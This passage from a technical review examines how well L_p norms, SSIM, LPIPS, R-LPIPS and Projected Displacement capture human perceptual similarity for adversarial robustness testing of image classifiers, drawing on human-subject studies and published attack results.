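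**L-infinity on small photographs.** The remaining study used another 100 CIFAR-10 images and an L-infinity distance of 0.1. Sharif and colleagues generated the attacks with projected gradient descent. After each step, they added an adjustment that raised SSIM with the original for the imperceptible attacks and lowered it for the perceptible ones.

The average accuracy of the participants was:

| Study | Benign images | Imperceptible attacks | Perceptible attacks |
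|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 = 6, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity = 0.1, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In all three studies, accuracy was significantly lower in the perceptible-attack condition than on benign images (p < 0.01). The imperceptible attacks made no significant difference for L0 (p = 0.34) or L2 (p ≈ 1), but they did for L-infinity (p < 0.01).

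The hand-edited digits gave the clearest result. Accuracy on them was 3%, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing, which means that people were reliably seeing a different digit. The majority answer was wrong for all 75 images. Average confidence was 4.19, close to the 4.47 for benign digits. The edits had changed the true label of these images, so a classifier that changed its answer to match would have been correct.

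On CIFAR-10, by contrast, people seem to have been unsure what many of the pictures showed, rather than clearly seeing a new object. Their average confidence fell from 4.31 on benign images to 2.97 under the perceptible L2 attacks, and from 4.45 to 3.04 under the L-infinity ones. When the correct label for an image is unclear, it is also hard to say whether a classifier has made a mistake.

### How far the results reach

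The studies show that misleading images exist at these distances, but not that ordinary attacks produce them. The misleading digits were drawn by hand, and the misleading photographs came from attacks that the researchers had steered towards a low SSIM. None of the three studies tested plain projected gradient descent, so they don't measure how often a standard attack returns an image that people would label differently. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks in earlier papers may still have been imperceptible.

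If the ball contains misleading images, a perfect score may be undesirable, as Muthukumar and colleagues later argued with their rose hip. But a measured score depends on the images that attacks find. If attacks rarely find misleading ones, the score will still be nearly right.

The radii are a more serious weakness. Sharif and colleagues call them commonly used in the abstract, but their L2 radius of 6 is 12 times the 0.5 that Croce and colleagues later adopted from the literature for RobustBench. Their L-infinity radius of 0.1 is about 3 times RobustBench's 8/255. Sharif and colleagues say they found no published limit for imperceptible L2 changes and chose 6 empirically. They took the 89% accuracy at this radius under imperceptible attacks as a sign that the choice was reasonable.

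The longest perturbation in the usual L-infinity ball has an L2 length of only 1.74. Shrinking a misleading perturbation from an L2 length of 6 to 0.5 reduces a change of 0.3 in a pixel value to 0.025, or about 6 steps out of 255. An image that confused 43% of viewers at full strength might then confuse hardly anyone.

The precedent for the L-infinity figure of 0.1 is also weaker than it looks. Sharif and colleagues took the figure from Goodfellow and colleagues, who had applied it to preprocessed CIFAR-10 data with a standard deviation of about 0.5. A step of 0.1 on that scale isn't the same as a tenth of a pixel's range.

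The study's results suggest that a radius of 0.1 was too large. Even the attacks meant to be imperceptible lowered accuracy from 91% to 79% and confidence from 4.45 to 3.98, although the researchers had raised the images' SSIM at every step. They admit that these images "were not completely imperceptible". A defender of norms could blame the drop on a badly chosen radius rather than on the norm itself. The gap between 79% and 36% is harder to explain that way, because the two sets of altered images had the same L-infinity distance. At that distance, the norm couldn't distinguish images that most people could still label from those that most couldn't.

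The L0 study doesn't depend on an inflated radius, because its hand edits were about the same size as those of a published attack. A limit strict enough to exclude most of the hand edits would also exclude most of that attack's results. However, this comparison uses averages, and the number of changed pixels varied a good deal from digit to digit. The evidence is strongest for L0, but L0 is the least popular of the three norms in current practice. The study also used a dataset in which a few strokes separate one class from another, and turning a ship into a truck would take many more changed pixels.

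Sharif and colleagues concede that lower thresholds might make the condition sufficient, because smaller changes may not be able to fool people, but they add that attacks might then fail to fool the networks too. This second point seems weak for L2 and L-infinity, because attacks at the smaller RobustBench radii still fool even the best networks on some images. Yet 8/255 may not be low enough to guarantee sufficiency, since *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reports that people also mislabel many of the images that the best network gets wrong.

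Lowering the threshold also has a cost. A smaller ball excludes more of the images that look different, but it excludes more of those that look alike as well. The distances in the paper show how far apart the two requirements are:

| Norm | Radius needed to include the rotated and shifted images | Distance at which misleading images exist |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | at least 3,010 of 3,072 values (98%) | 4.48% of pixels on average, on MNIST |
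| L2 | at least 15.83 | 6 |
| L-infinity | at least 0.87 | 0.1 |

For L-infinity, being within ε can be necessary for two inputs to look alike only if ε is at least 0.87, and sufficient only if ε is below 0.1. No radius meets both requirements, and the same is true of L2, so an L_p norm fails as a definition of what looks alike whatever radius we choose. The argument is no weaker if the radius normally used is smaller, because a smaller radius is even further below the one necessity requires.

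Robustness testing doesn't need a full definition of similarity, though. Supporters of the norms already accept that a high score is little evidence about changes outside the ball, so they don't need L_p closeness to be necessary for similarity. They do need it to be sufficient, at least for images to keep their labels, because otherwise low scores are doubtful too. The dispute over robust accuracy therefore depends on what people see at radii of 0.5 and 8/255, which the 2018 studies didn't test.

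Sharif and colleagues also measured similarity indirectly, by asking participants to label the images. A participant who labels an altered ship "ship" may still see that something is wrong with the picture. Sharif and colleagues say that some threat models call for a stricter test of whether people notice the change, for example when a disguised person wants to fool a surveillance system without attracting the attention of airport security staff. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) criticizes the indirect measure, the preset radii and the testing of only three norms. But asking for labels was the right test for robust accuracy, which depends only on whether the label stays the same.

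### Alternatives to a single norm and radius

Sharif and colleagues consider several ways to repair the condition and find a problem with each.

One option is to give every image its own threshold, ε. A busy photograph might tolerate a larger change than a plain one, so separate thresholds could exclude misleading images without shrinking the L_p ball around every image. Attackers who need thousands of examples would have to set these thresholds automatically, but no principled method for doing so existed. Without one, a person might have to check every image.

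Per-image thresholds can make the condition sufficient, but the L2 study shows that they can't make it necessary. The researchers made both sets of altered photographs from the same 100 originals, each at a distance of 6 from its original. People labelled one set with 89% accuracy and the other with 57%. Any threshold low enough to exclude the misleading version of a photograph also excludes the harmless version at the same distance.

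Another option is to replace the norm with structural similarity (SSIM), but it does badly on small geometric changes. Sharif and colleagues report an SSIM of only 0.36 for a pair of images that differ by one such change. SSIM can also be high when the subject has changed. Two pictures of different animals had an SSIM of 0.89. The researchers also swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig, and the resulting portrait had an SSIM of 0.95 with a portrait of a different person.

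They then added uniform noise to the original images. The noisy animal scored 0.77 and the noisy portrait 0.87. By SSIM, each original was therefore closer to a picture of a different subject than to a noisy copy of itself. A threshold that accepted the noisy animal would also accept the wrong animal. Like a small L_p distance, a high SSIM score is neither necessary nor sufficient for similarity. Sen and colleagues later found that neither SSIM nor a distance based on a neural network's internal activations matched human judgements.

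Jang and colleagues proposed measuring how much a perturbation changes an image's edges, its gradients (how brightness changes from pixel to pixel) and its Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of waves. Sharif and colleagues considered this a step in the right direction but wanted more validation. They suspected that a slight rotation might change the gradients a lot, in which case the measure would wrongly treat images that look alike as different.

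Combining the measures seems natural if they have different weaknesses. Let A be "the L-infinity distance is at most 0.1" and B be "the SSIM is at least 0.9". A rule might require both A and B, or accept either one.

Suppose a rule accepts an image as similar to the original only if it meets conditions A and B, where A limits the L-infinity distance between them. A slightly rotated image looks like the original but fails A, because its L-infinity distance is at least 0.87, so it fails the combined rule whatever B is. Adding conditions with "and" can only remove images from the accepted set, so if A is not necessary for similarity, neither is "A and B".

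Now suppose the rule is "A or B". The misleading photographs in the L-infinity study satisfy A, so they satisfy the combined rule even if their SSIM is very low. Adding a condition with "or" never removes an image that A wrongly accepted, so joining insufficient conditions this way always gives another insufficient condition.

Adding a second condition to the norm with "and" can still fix one fault, and adding one with "or" can fix the other. Requiring a high SSIM as well as a small norm would exclude many of the misleading photographs, because the researchers deliberately lowered their SSIM. Accepting small rotations as an alternative to a small norm would include many similar-looking images that the norm alone excludes. L_p norms have both faults, so neither "and" nor "or" is enough by itself.

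A rule that combines measures could do better, for example by allowing a small rotation followed by a change that has both a small norm and a high SSIM. The logical argument doesn't rule this out, and Sharif and colleagues call combined metrics a potentially promising direction. Engstrom and colleagues likewise saw combining pixel distances with rotations as the next step towards the right notion of similarity. But if the rule only adds rotations to the existing ball, every misleading image in the ball remains, because a rotation of zero degrees is also allowed. Researchers would still have to test whether the images a combined rule accepts look alike to people.

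Sharif and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers supplement their metrics with studies of human participants, at least until someone finds a better measure. *SCOOTER* (2025) offers a study design and reusable code for such studies of unrestricted attacks, which don't have to stay inside a norm ball. In more than 30,000 crowd-sourced ratings, people easily distinguished authentic images from those altered by such attacks, although earlier papers had described the changes as imperceptible.

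## The case for replacing L_p norms with another distance

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter found no radius at which an L_p norm works as a definition of which images look alike. One response is that only the distance needs replacing. A distance closer to human judgement would exclude images that people label differently from the original and include slightly shifted or recoloured versions that they label the same.

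SSIM was one candidate to replace the norms in 2018, but it turned out to have the same two faults. Much of the later work builds on LPIPS, which measures the distance between two images by comparing how a neural network responds to them.

### How LPIPS compares two images

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. Despite the name, a higher value means the images are less alike. LPIPS uses a convolutional network, which processes an image in layers. Each layer produces a grid of positions, and each position holds a list of numbers called activations, one for each pattern the layer detects.

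1. Run both images through the same network and record the activations at several layers. AlexNet, a small classifier from 2012, supplies five.
2. At each position, scale the list of activations to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's and multiply each difference by a weight for that pattern.
4. Square the results and add them up, average over the positions in each layer, then sum over the layers.

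As a formula,

d(x, x′) = Σ_l (1/N_l) Σ_i ‖w_l ⊙ (a_{l,i} − a′_{l,i})‖₂²,

where a_{l,i} and a′_{l,i} are the scaled activations of the two images at position i of layer l, N_l is the number of positions, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

For example, a single layer has four positions, two patterns and weights of 1. At one position, the activations are (3, 4) for the original image and (4, 3) for the altered one. Scaling each pair to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the squared difference is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the other three positions match, the distance is 0.08/4 = 0.02. Activations of (6, 8) in the altered image would add nothing to the distance, because they also scale to (0.6, 0.8). The distance therefore depends on the mix of patterns at each position, not on how strong they are overall.

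Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgements and kept the network fixed. When they retrained the whole network on those judgements, it did better on the kinds of distortion it had trained on but worse on the output of real image-processing software.

### Agreement with people's choices

The judgements come from BAPPS, a collection of about 484,000 answers that Zhang and colleagues gathered online. In the main task, a participant sees a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and picks the version closer to the original. Some distortions are familiar, such as noise, blur, shifts and compression. Others come from neural networks or software that sharpens, colours or interpolates images.

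Five people judged each test comparison. To score a distance, the researchers check which version it places closer to the original and give credit for every person who chose the same one. If four out of five did, the credit is 80%. Ghildyal and Liu (2023) list the results in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, for all 36,344 test comparisons and for the 12,227 on which all five people agreed:

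| Distance | All comparisons | Unanimous comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 63.2% | 79.7% |
| SSIM | 63.1% | 80.8% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 69.8% | 92.4% |

Guessing would score 50%. Zhang and colleagues put people's agreement with one another at 73.9%, so LPIPS closes about three fifths of the gap between L2 and people. A distance could score above 73.9%, though. When opinion splits four to one, two randomly drawn answers agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a distance that always matches the majority scores 80%. The unanimous cases are easier to interpret. L2 gets about one in five of them wrong, and LPIPS about one in thirteen.

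BAPPS provides evidence about ordinary distortions of small image patches, not distortions designed by an attacker. Participants chose which of two distorted patches looked closer to the original, but didn't say whether the object had turned into something else. Even a distance that ranks distortions well doesn't determine how large a change a classifier should withstand.

Better classifiers do not reliably produce better distances. Zhang and colleagues concluded that networks whose features are good for classification also tend to model human similarity judgements well. But *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites a 2022 study in which more accurate classifiers could match human judgements on BAPPS less well.

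### A threat model based on LPIPS

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) turned LPIPS into a threat model in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. Ideally, they would have allowed the attacker every image that people can't distinguish from the original. Nobody can compute that set, so they used LPIPS in place of human perception. An altered image x̃ is adversarial in their sense if

f(x̃) ≠ y and ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖₂ ≤ ε,

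where φ(x) is the full list of scaled activations for x. They left out the fitted weights, which Zhang and colleagues had found LPIPS could do without. The second condition is still an L2 limit, but it applies to activations instead of pixels.

To check the substitution, they asked people on a crowdsourcing site to compare original and attacked photographs. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the other image for a second, and said whether the two were the same. The study covered seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. It collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. When the images were identical, people called them different only 4.1% of the time.

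The average LPIPS distance of an attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed it. L2 did worse than even LPIPS computed with an untrained network. This is good evidence that LPIPS puts different kinds of attack on a common scale. But the correlation is between averages, so it is weaker evidence of how well LPIPS would judge a single image. The study also used the stricter standard of whether people notice any change.

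Attacking within an LPIPS limit is harder than within a norm ball. Let g be the gradient of the loss and J the matrix of slopes that converts a small pixel change δ into a change in activations. The best first-order step maximises g·δ subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η, where η is the step size, and points in the direction (JᵀJ)⁻¹g. Suppose an image has two pixel values with equal slopes in the loss, g = (1, 1), but the activations are twice as sensitive to the first value. An L2 step would change both equally. The LPIPS step is η · (0.22, 0.89), which changes the second value four times as much as the first.

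J is far too large to invert for a real network, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximate this step, and they also approximate the projection back into the permitted set. Their stronger method, the Lagrangian perceptual attack, avoids projecting at every step. It maximises

loss − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε),

which subtracts a penalty once the image leaves the permitted set, and it adjusts λ until the result fits the limit.

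Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of this attack to generate training images. The training is almost as fast as ordinary adversarial training because the attack does not search over λ and skips the final projection. Some images may therefore exceed the limit, which is harmless in training but would invalidate a test.

The results on CIFAR-10, with LPIPS computed by AlexNet, were:

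| Attack | L-infinity training | L2 training | Perceptual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 85.0% | 71.6% |
| L-infinity, radius 8/255 | 49.0% | 39.5% | 28.7% |
| L2, radius 1 | 19.2% | 47.8% | 33.3% |
| Spatial distortion | 4.8% | 7.8% | 64.5% |
| Recolouring | 54.5% | 53.5% | 67.5% |
| Worst of these four attacks | 1.0% | 4.0% | 27.8% |
| Lagrangian perceptual attack | 0.0% | 0.3% | 9.8% |

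The perceptually trained network beat a network trained on all four attacks in the middle of the table at once, even though its own training included none of them. The network trained on all four scored 21.4% against the worst of them and took four times as long to train. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, perceptual training scored 32.5% against the worst of five attacks, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L-infinity training.

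Laidlaw and colleagues explain the gain by comparing the sizes of different attacks. Spatial and recolouring attacks can be many times larger in an L_p norm than ordinary L_p attacks, so a norm ball that covered them all would be too large to train on. In LPIPS, attacks have similar sizes if people notice them at about the same rate, so one moderate radius covers them. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* reports even better results from combining perceptual training with variation regularisation, which penalises how much a network's features can vary within the threat model.

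The perceptually trained CIFAR-10 network has broader protection, but its accuracy was lower than that of the L-infinity-trained network, by 15 points on unaltered images and 20 points at the usual L-infinity radius. It would therefore rank far lower on a leaderboard for that norm. It is the better choice only if the attacker might use something other than a small L-infinity change.

A method that works well for training classifiers may also not work well for scoring them. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend accuracy under the Lagrangian attack as a proxy for robustness to many threats, since the classifier with the highest accuracy under it also did best on the other attacks. But nine of the 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers they tested scored 1.1% or less. Five scored exactly 0.0%, although their average accuracy on attacks they hadn't trained against ranged from 0.1% to 23.3%. At the LPIPS radius used,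 the test mostly shows that these classifiers all fail, though a smaller radius might separate them.

### Attacks on the distance itself

LPIPS depends on a neural network, so an attacker can target it the same way as a classifier. Ghildyal and Liu tested this on the 12,227 BAPPS comparisons on which all human raters agreed. They took the version that a distance had ranked closer to the original and altered it slightly, trying to make the distance rank the other version closer. Their projected gradient descent attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 4/255. A separate attack could change a single pixel by any amount.

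The table gives the share of correct choices that each attack reversed. The last column is the accuracy left if an attacker uses gradient descent on every comparison the distance originally got right. DISTS is another distance based on a neural network.

| Distance | Accuracy before attack | Reversed by gradient descent | Reversed by one pixel | Accuracy left after gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
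| L2 | 80% | 24% | 43% | 61% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 18% | 38% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92% | 78% | 82% | 20% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 67% | 72% |

LPIPS went from the most accurate of the four to the least. L2 was more robust because adding δ to an image can't change its L2 distance from another image by more than the length of δ, so a small perturbation can reverse a comparison only when the two distances are already close. The network activations that LPIPS compares have no comparably tight limit, and small changes in pixels can change them greatly. DISTS shows that a learned distance needn't be as fragile as LPIPS under gradient attacks, though changing one pixel still reversed two thirds of its correct choices.

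Attackers can make a distance rank images incorrectly without having access to it. Ghildyal and Liu made 2,726 altered images by warping pictures slightly until LPIPS changed its ranking. The same images reversed 2% to 31% of the correct rankings from 18 other distances. Adding 20 steps of gradient descent raised that range to 10% to 43%. They judged the changes imperceptible from the size of the pixel differences and by looking at the images, but did not survey other people.

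These attacks make LPIPS too large for a change that people can barely see, so a robustness test based on LPIPS would leave such images out. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) pushed nearly all the ImageNet-100 validation images beyond an LPIPS distance of 0.5 by changing each pixel value by at most 0.05, about 13/255. They take 0.5 as the point where people start to see a difference, based on the study by Laidlaw and colleagues.

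LPIPS could also err in the other direction and let visibly altered images into the test. The Lagrangian attack would tend to find such images because it searches for adversarial images within the LPIPS limit. But the human study included images from that attack, and they fitted the same relation between LPIPS and noticeability as the rest. So LPIPS seems more likely to exclude harmless-looking changes than to admit obvious ones, and testers could catch many of the excluded changes by also running an L-infinity test.

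### Distances trained to resist attack

The natural reply is to defend the distance as one would a classifier. R-LPIPS applies adversarial training to LPIPS. While fitting the weights to BAPPS, Ghazanfari and colleagues perturb one of the two distorted versions of each image to make the distance contradict human judgments. They leave the underlying AlexNet unchanged.

The improvement on BAPPS is modest. Averaged over the six kinds of test image, R-LPIPS scored 62.4% under an L-infinity attack on one version of the image, compared with 59.9% for LPIPS. Without an attack, R-LPIPS scored 69.2% and LPIPS 69.8%. On colourised images, R-LPIPS did slightly worse than LPIPS under attack.

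The attack in this test was probably weak, too. When Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked both versions at once, LPIPS still averaged 58.7%. Ghildyal and Liu used a radius no larger than theirs and reversed 78% of LPIPS's correct choices on the unanimous comparisons, which ought to be the hardest to reverse. A stronger attack might therefore lower R-LPIPS's score much further.

In another experiment, R-LPIPS gave low distances to the images that had raised LPIPS above 0.5, and it stayed below 0.5 even when the attack targeted R-LPIPS itself. But the two distances use different weights, so 0.5 may not mean the same thing in both, and a distance that gave small values to everything would also pass this test.

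The same doubt applies to Ghazanfari and colleagues' attack on perceptually trained classifiers. Under the Lagrangian attack with a limit of 0.5, the accuracy of the AlexNet-based CIFAR-10 model fell from 9.8% to 0.2% when the limit was measured by R-LPIPS instead of LPIPS. They conclude that R-LPIPS produces stronger attacks, and they describe the changes to the images as invisible. But no human study calibrated the new limit, so it may have allowed larger changes than the old one.

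Other attempts to harden LPIPS have had mixed results. E-LPIPS averages the distance over many randomly transformed copies of the images, yet the bent images from Ghildyal and Liu's transfer test reversed 21% of its correct choices. A version built to tolerate small shifts got 91% of those comparisons right before the attack, and the bent images reversed only 4% of its correct choices, the same share as for L2. Ghildyal and Liu designed the attack against ordinary LPIPS, so an attack designed against the shift-tolerant version could reverse more.

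R-LPIPS has no guarantee of robustness. Ghazanfari and colleagues followed it later in 2023 with LipSim, which they present as provably robust. Muthukumar and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2025 that all neural perceptual distances are vulnerable to attack, citing the LipSim paper among others in support.

### Projected Displacement

Muthukumar and colleagues score a perturbation without using neural networks. Their score, Projected Displacement (PD), depends on whether the perturbation moves an image towards another class and on how far away that class is.

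Starting from an image x, call a direction u unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. Let g(x, u) be the distance from x to the point where the label changes. The score is

PD(x, δ) = max over unsafe u of max(δ·u, 0) / g(x, u).

The product δ·u measures how far δ extends in the direction u. Dividing by g expresses this as a fraction of the distance to the other class, and the outer maximum selects the direction in which that fraction is largest.

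If a perturbation δ changes the true label, its direction is unsafe and it extends past the boundary, so its score exceeds 1. A limit of 1 therefore excludes every such perturbation. A classifier that always gives the true label would have 100% robust accuracy within this limit, which answers the earlier objection that perfect robust accuracy may be undesirable.

Nobody knows the true boundary for photographs, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate it from training images. They treat the direction from x to each training image x̃ of another class as unsafe. They set g to half the distance between the two images, since the label presumably changes somewhere between them. To save computation, they keep 50 representative images per class, which for ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives 49,950 directions around each photograph.

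Consider an "image" with two values, x = (0.5, 0.5), and two reference images from other classes, at (0.7, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). They lie 0.2 and 0.5 away, so g is 0.1 and 0.25. The three perturbations below all have the same L2 and L-infinity size:

| Perturbation | L2 and L-infinity size | Progress towards first image | Progress towards second image | PD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1/0.1 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
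| (0, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (−0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of 1, the first value can rise by at most 0.1 and the second by at most 0.25. Both can fall as far as the pixel range allows. The permitted set has flat boundaries, so an attacker can project back onto it efficiently, which isn't possible with a distance based on a neural network.

Muthukumar and colleagues changed the rose hip photograph in four ways, each with an L-infinity size of 240/255. One version has Gaussian noise, one shows another class, one has motion blur, and one has altered colour saturation. The fruit stays recognisable in the last two. Although the four changes are equal in the norm, their PD scores differ according to how close each comes to changing the class.

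They then compared PD with L-infinity and with DreamSim, a learned distance fine-tuned on many human similarity judgements. They applied 30 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity to 5,000 ImageNet photographs and treated all these changes as safe. For unsafe changes, they used the difference between two photographs of different classes, which turns the first photograph into the second when added to it.

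Many of the safe changes were as large in L-infinity as the unsafe ones. With either PD or DreamSim, a single threshold could accept most corruptions and reject the unsafe changes. Some blurred and noisy images that people can still recognise scored lower under PD than under DreamSim, and severe weather effects scored high under both. PD needs no pretrained network or human ratings, so it would be useful for tasks where people find similarity hard to judge.

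Replacing an entire photograph is an easy change to detect, though, and PD defines its unsafe directions by differences of this kind. The comparison contains no small edits that alter the label, like the redrawn digits of 2018, and PD could do badly on those. Since δ·u is never more than the L2 length of δ, any perturbation shorter than half the distance to the nearest reference image scores below 1. If a 3 lies 10 units from the nearest reference image of another digit, and someone turns it into an 8 with an edit of length 3, the edit scores at most 3/5 = 0.6, so PD would classify it as safe.

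More training data would reduce this problem, because each extra reference image can only raise a perturbation's score. But it would also change the test, so two teams with different training sets, or with 20 reference images per class instead of 50, would measure robustness against different sets of perturbations. The score can also miss changes of label when a class has few examples. In the two-value example, if a third class begins at (0.42, 0.5) but has no reference image, the perturbation (−0.1, 0) changes the label and still scores 0. A mislabelled near-copy of x would have the opposite effect, ruling out almost any movement towards that copy.

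Muthukumar and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench with PD and an L-infinity limit together. They ran AutoAttack with an L-infinity radius of 16/255, four times the usual radius, and then projected the perturbations onto the set that PD allows.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy, L-infinity only | Robust accuracy, L-infinity and PD |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% |
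| ConvNeXt-B | 10% | 19% |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9% | 19% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% |

Muthukumar and colleagues interpret the higher scores as a sign that PD removes unsafe perturbations. But any extra restriction on the attacker should raise the scores, whether or not the perturbations it removes are unsafe. Projecting after the attack may also weaken it, since AutoAttack searched without the PD limit, and the researchers say that adapted attacks often give lower scores. The change in order is more informative, with XCiT-L12 moving from last place to fifth. But the L-infinity limit excluded the strong blur and noise that motivated PD, so the experiment doesn't show how these classifiers handle them.

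SCOOTER, also from 2025, uses human ratings of the altered images instead of a distance formula. RobustBench's adversarial rankings for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet still used L-infinity and L2 radii in 2026.

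## What people notice, and whether small-norm changes keep the true label

Robust accuracy depends only on the label, so L_p norms could be good enough for measuring it even if they don't predict what people notice. Researchers have tested noticing and labelling separately. They found that L_p norms are poor predictors of what people notice, and that how reliably small-norm changes keep the true label depends on the radius.

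### When a change becomes noticeable

Sen and colleagues tested the norms without choosing a radius in advance. They used ImageNet photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and prepared ten kinds of perturbation for each. Participants pressed keys to strengthen or weaken a perturbation one step at a time, and submitted the picture when the change became just noticeable.

Of the 68 people who took part online, Sen and colleagues kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks. These were extra trials in which the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20, and participants had to stop between steps 18 and 22 to pass.

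Two of the perturbations came from standard attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. The other eight moved a chosen set of pixel values by the same amount, which makes their norms easy to compute. If s values move by a steps each and the rest stay put, the L_p norm is

a · s^(1/p).

If two perturbations change the same number of values, the factor s^(1/p) is the same for both, whatever p is. Someone who judged the photograph by an L_p norm would therefore notice both at the same a. On the cat, Sen and colleagues changed the red value of 288 pixels, either scattered at random or placed around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered pixels at 62 steps out of 255 and the pixels around the eyes at 37. Chance would very rarely produce such a gap (p-value 0.0000095), and no L_p norm explains it.

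What people notice also depends on which colour values change. In the panda image, participants noticed a change to the red values of 288 random pixels at 57.5 steps. When the same number of changes covered all three colour values of 96 pixels, they noticed at 31 steps.

The change to the panda was harder to see when more values were changed by the same amount, which the norms also imply can't happen. The median participant noticed a change to a central square of 101 by 101 pixels at 6 steps, but noticed a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edges of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

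For the usual norms, they compared the sizes at which different perturbations of the same photograph became noticeable. If a norm matched perception, the two sizes in each row would be equal:

| Norm | Photograph | Noticed at a small norm | Noticed at a large norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Panda | 96 random pixels: 8,928 | Fast gradient sign: 1,068,581 | 120 |
| L2 | Macaw | Projected gradient descent: 1,049 | Whole picture: 4,402 | 4.2 |
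| L-infinity | Cat | 101-by-101 square: 12 | 8-by-12 box: 35 | 2.9 |

The sizes are in steps of 1/255. The ratios don't rank the norms, because each row uses a different photograph and pair of perturbations.

Three alternatives to the norms, including earth mover's distance and SSIM, also failed to match what people notice. Sen and colleagues computed earth mover's distance as how far pixel values must move to turn one image's histogram into the other's, which ignores where the pixels are. In the cat image, this distance was far larger for a barely noticeable change to the whole picture than for a barely noticeable change to a small box. SSIM also gave different scores to changes that people had found equally noticeable.

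The remaining alternative was the distance between activations in the last hidden layer of Inception v3. On the macaw, the median just-noticeable distance was 1.8 for scattered red pixels and 13.6 for projected gradient descent. This was a hard test for a learned distance, because the attack targeted Inception v3 itself and so would be expected to change its activations. This result doesn't contradict Laidlaw and colleagues' later finding that LPIPS, averaged over many images, tracks how often people notice different attacks.

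To find the best approximation, Sen and colleagues divided each just-noticeable distance by the size of the original photograph and looked for the measure whose values varied least. The L3 norm's values varied less than those of the other norms, SSIM and earth mover's distance, but still varied a good deal.

A p near 3 may have come out best because it is a compromise, since every pair of perturbations implies a different norm. On the cat, the small box covers 288 values and the large square covers 30,603, and the median just-noticeable changes were 35 and 12 steps. These changes have equal norms if 35 · 288^(1/p) = 12 · 30,603^(1/p), which gives p ≈ 4.4. On the panda, the medians for the 96 random pixels and the large square were 31 and 6 steps, which gives p ≈ 2.8.

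Three photographs are too few to set a general threshold for when people notice a change, but one clear exception is enough to reject the claim that one norm works for every image. The failure doesn't seem to come from people disagreeing with one another. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) had participants steer an attack by picking the candidates that looked closest to the original, which took around ten questions per attack. They found that people's judgements of closeness were consistent with one another but could differ from a ranking by L1.

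The median participant began to notice the fast gradient sign method's changes to the panda at roughly 4/255, the usual ImageNet radius. The median L1 size was 1,068,581, and the method changes almost all of the picture's 268,203 values by the same amount, so each changed by about 4 steps out of 255. Participants could compare the picture with the original, though, which a person checking images for tampering usually can't do. They also weren't asked what the picture showed, so the study didn't test whether they still recognized the panda.

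### Changes that people relabel and classifiers ignore

An ordinary attack tries to change the classifier's answer without changing the true label. An invariance attack instead changes what people see while the classifier's answer stays the same. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues argue that training a classifier to resist ordinary attacks can make it more vulnerable to invariance attacks.

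In their example with handwritten digits, a classifier first turns every pixel below 0.5 into 0 and every other pixel into 1. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so this loses little information. It also makes the classifier very robust in L-infinity, because a change of less than 0.5 to a pure 0 or 1 is erased before the image reaches the network. But an attacker can take a 1 and add the missing strokes of a 4 at a value of 0.49. People then see a 4, while the network receives the same input as before and still outputs "1".

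In a follow-up by an overlapping team, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define a successful attack within radius ε by three conditions:

- f(x + δ) = f(x), so the classifier's answer hasn't changed.
- People give x + δ a new label, and it is a real class rather than "unrecognisable".
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained classifiers to withstand large perturbations. To alter a digit, their program rotated, shifted, sheared and resized the training images of other digits to find a close match. For L-infinity, it then moved every pixel of the original towards the match by at most ε.

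For L0, the program grouped the pixels that differed substantially into clusters and tried changing only some of the clusters. For instance, erasing the strokes that close the loops is enough to turn an 8 into a 3. A generative model picked the most convincing result, which halved the number of changed pixels on average. Successful attacks changed an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels, or about 3%.

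The program altered 100 test digits for each attack. One of the researchers also altered 50 by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unmodified. Tramèr and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit gave it the same new label.

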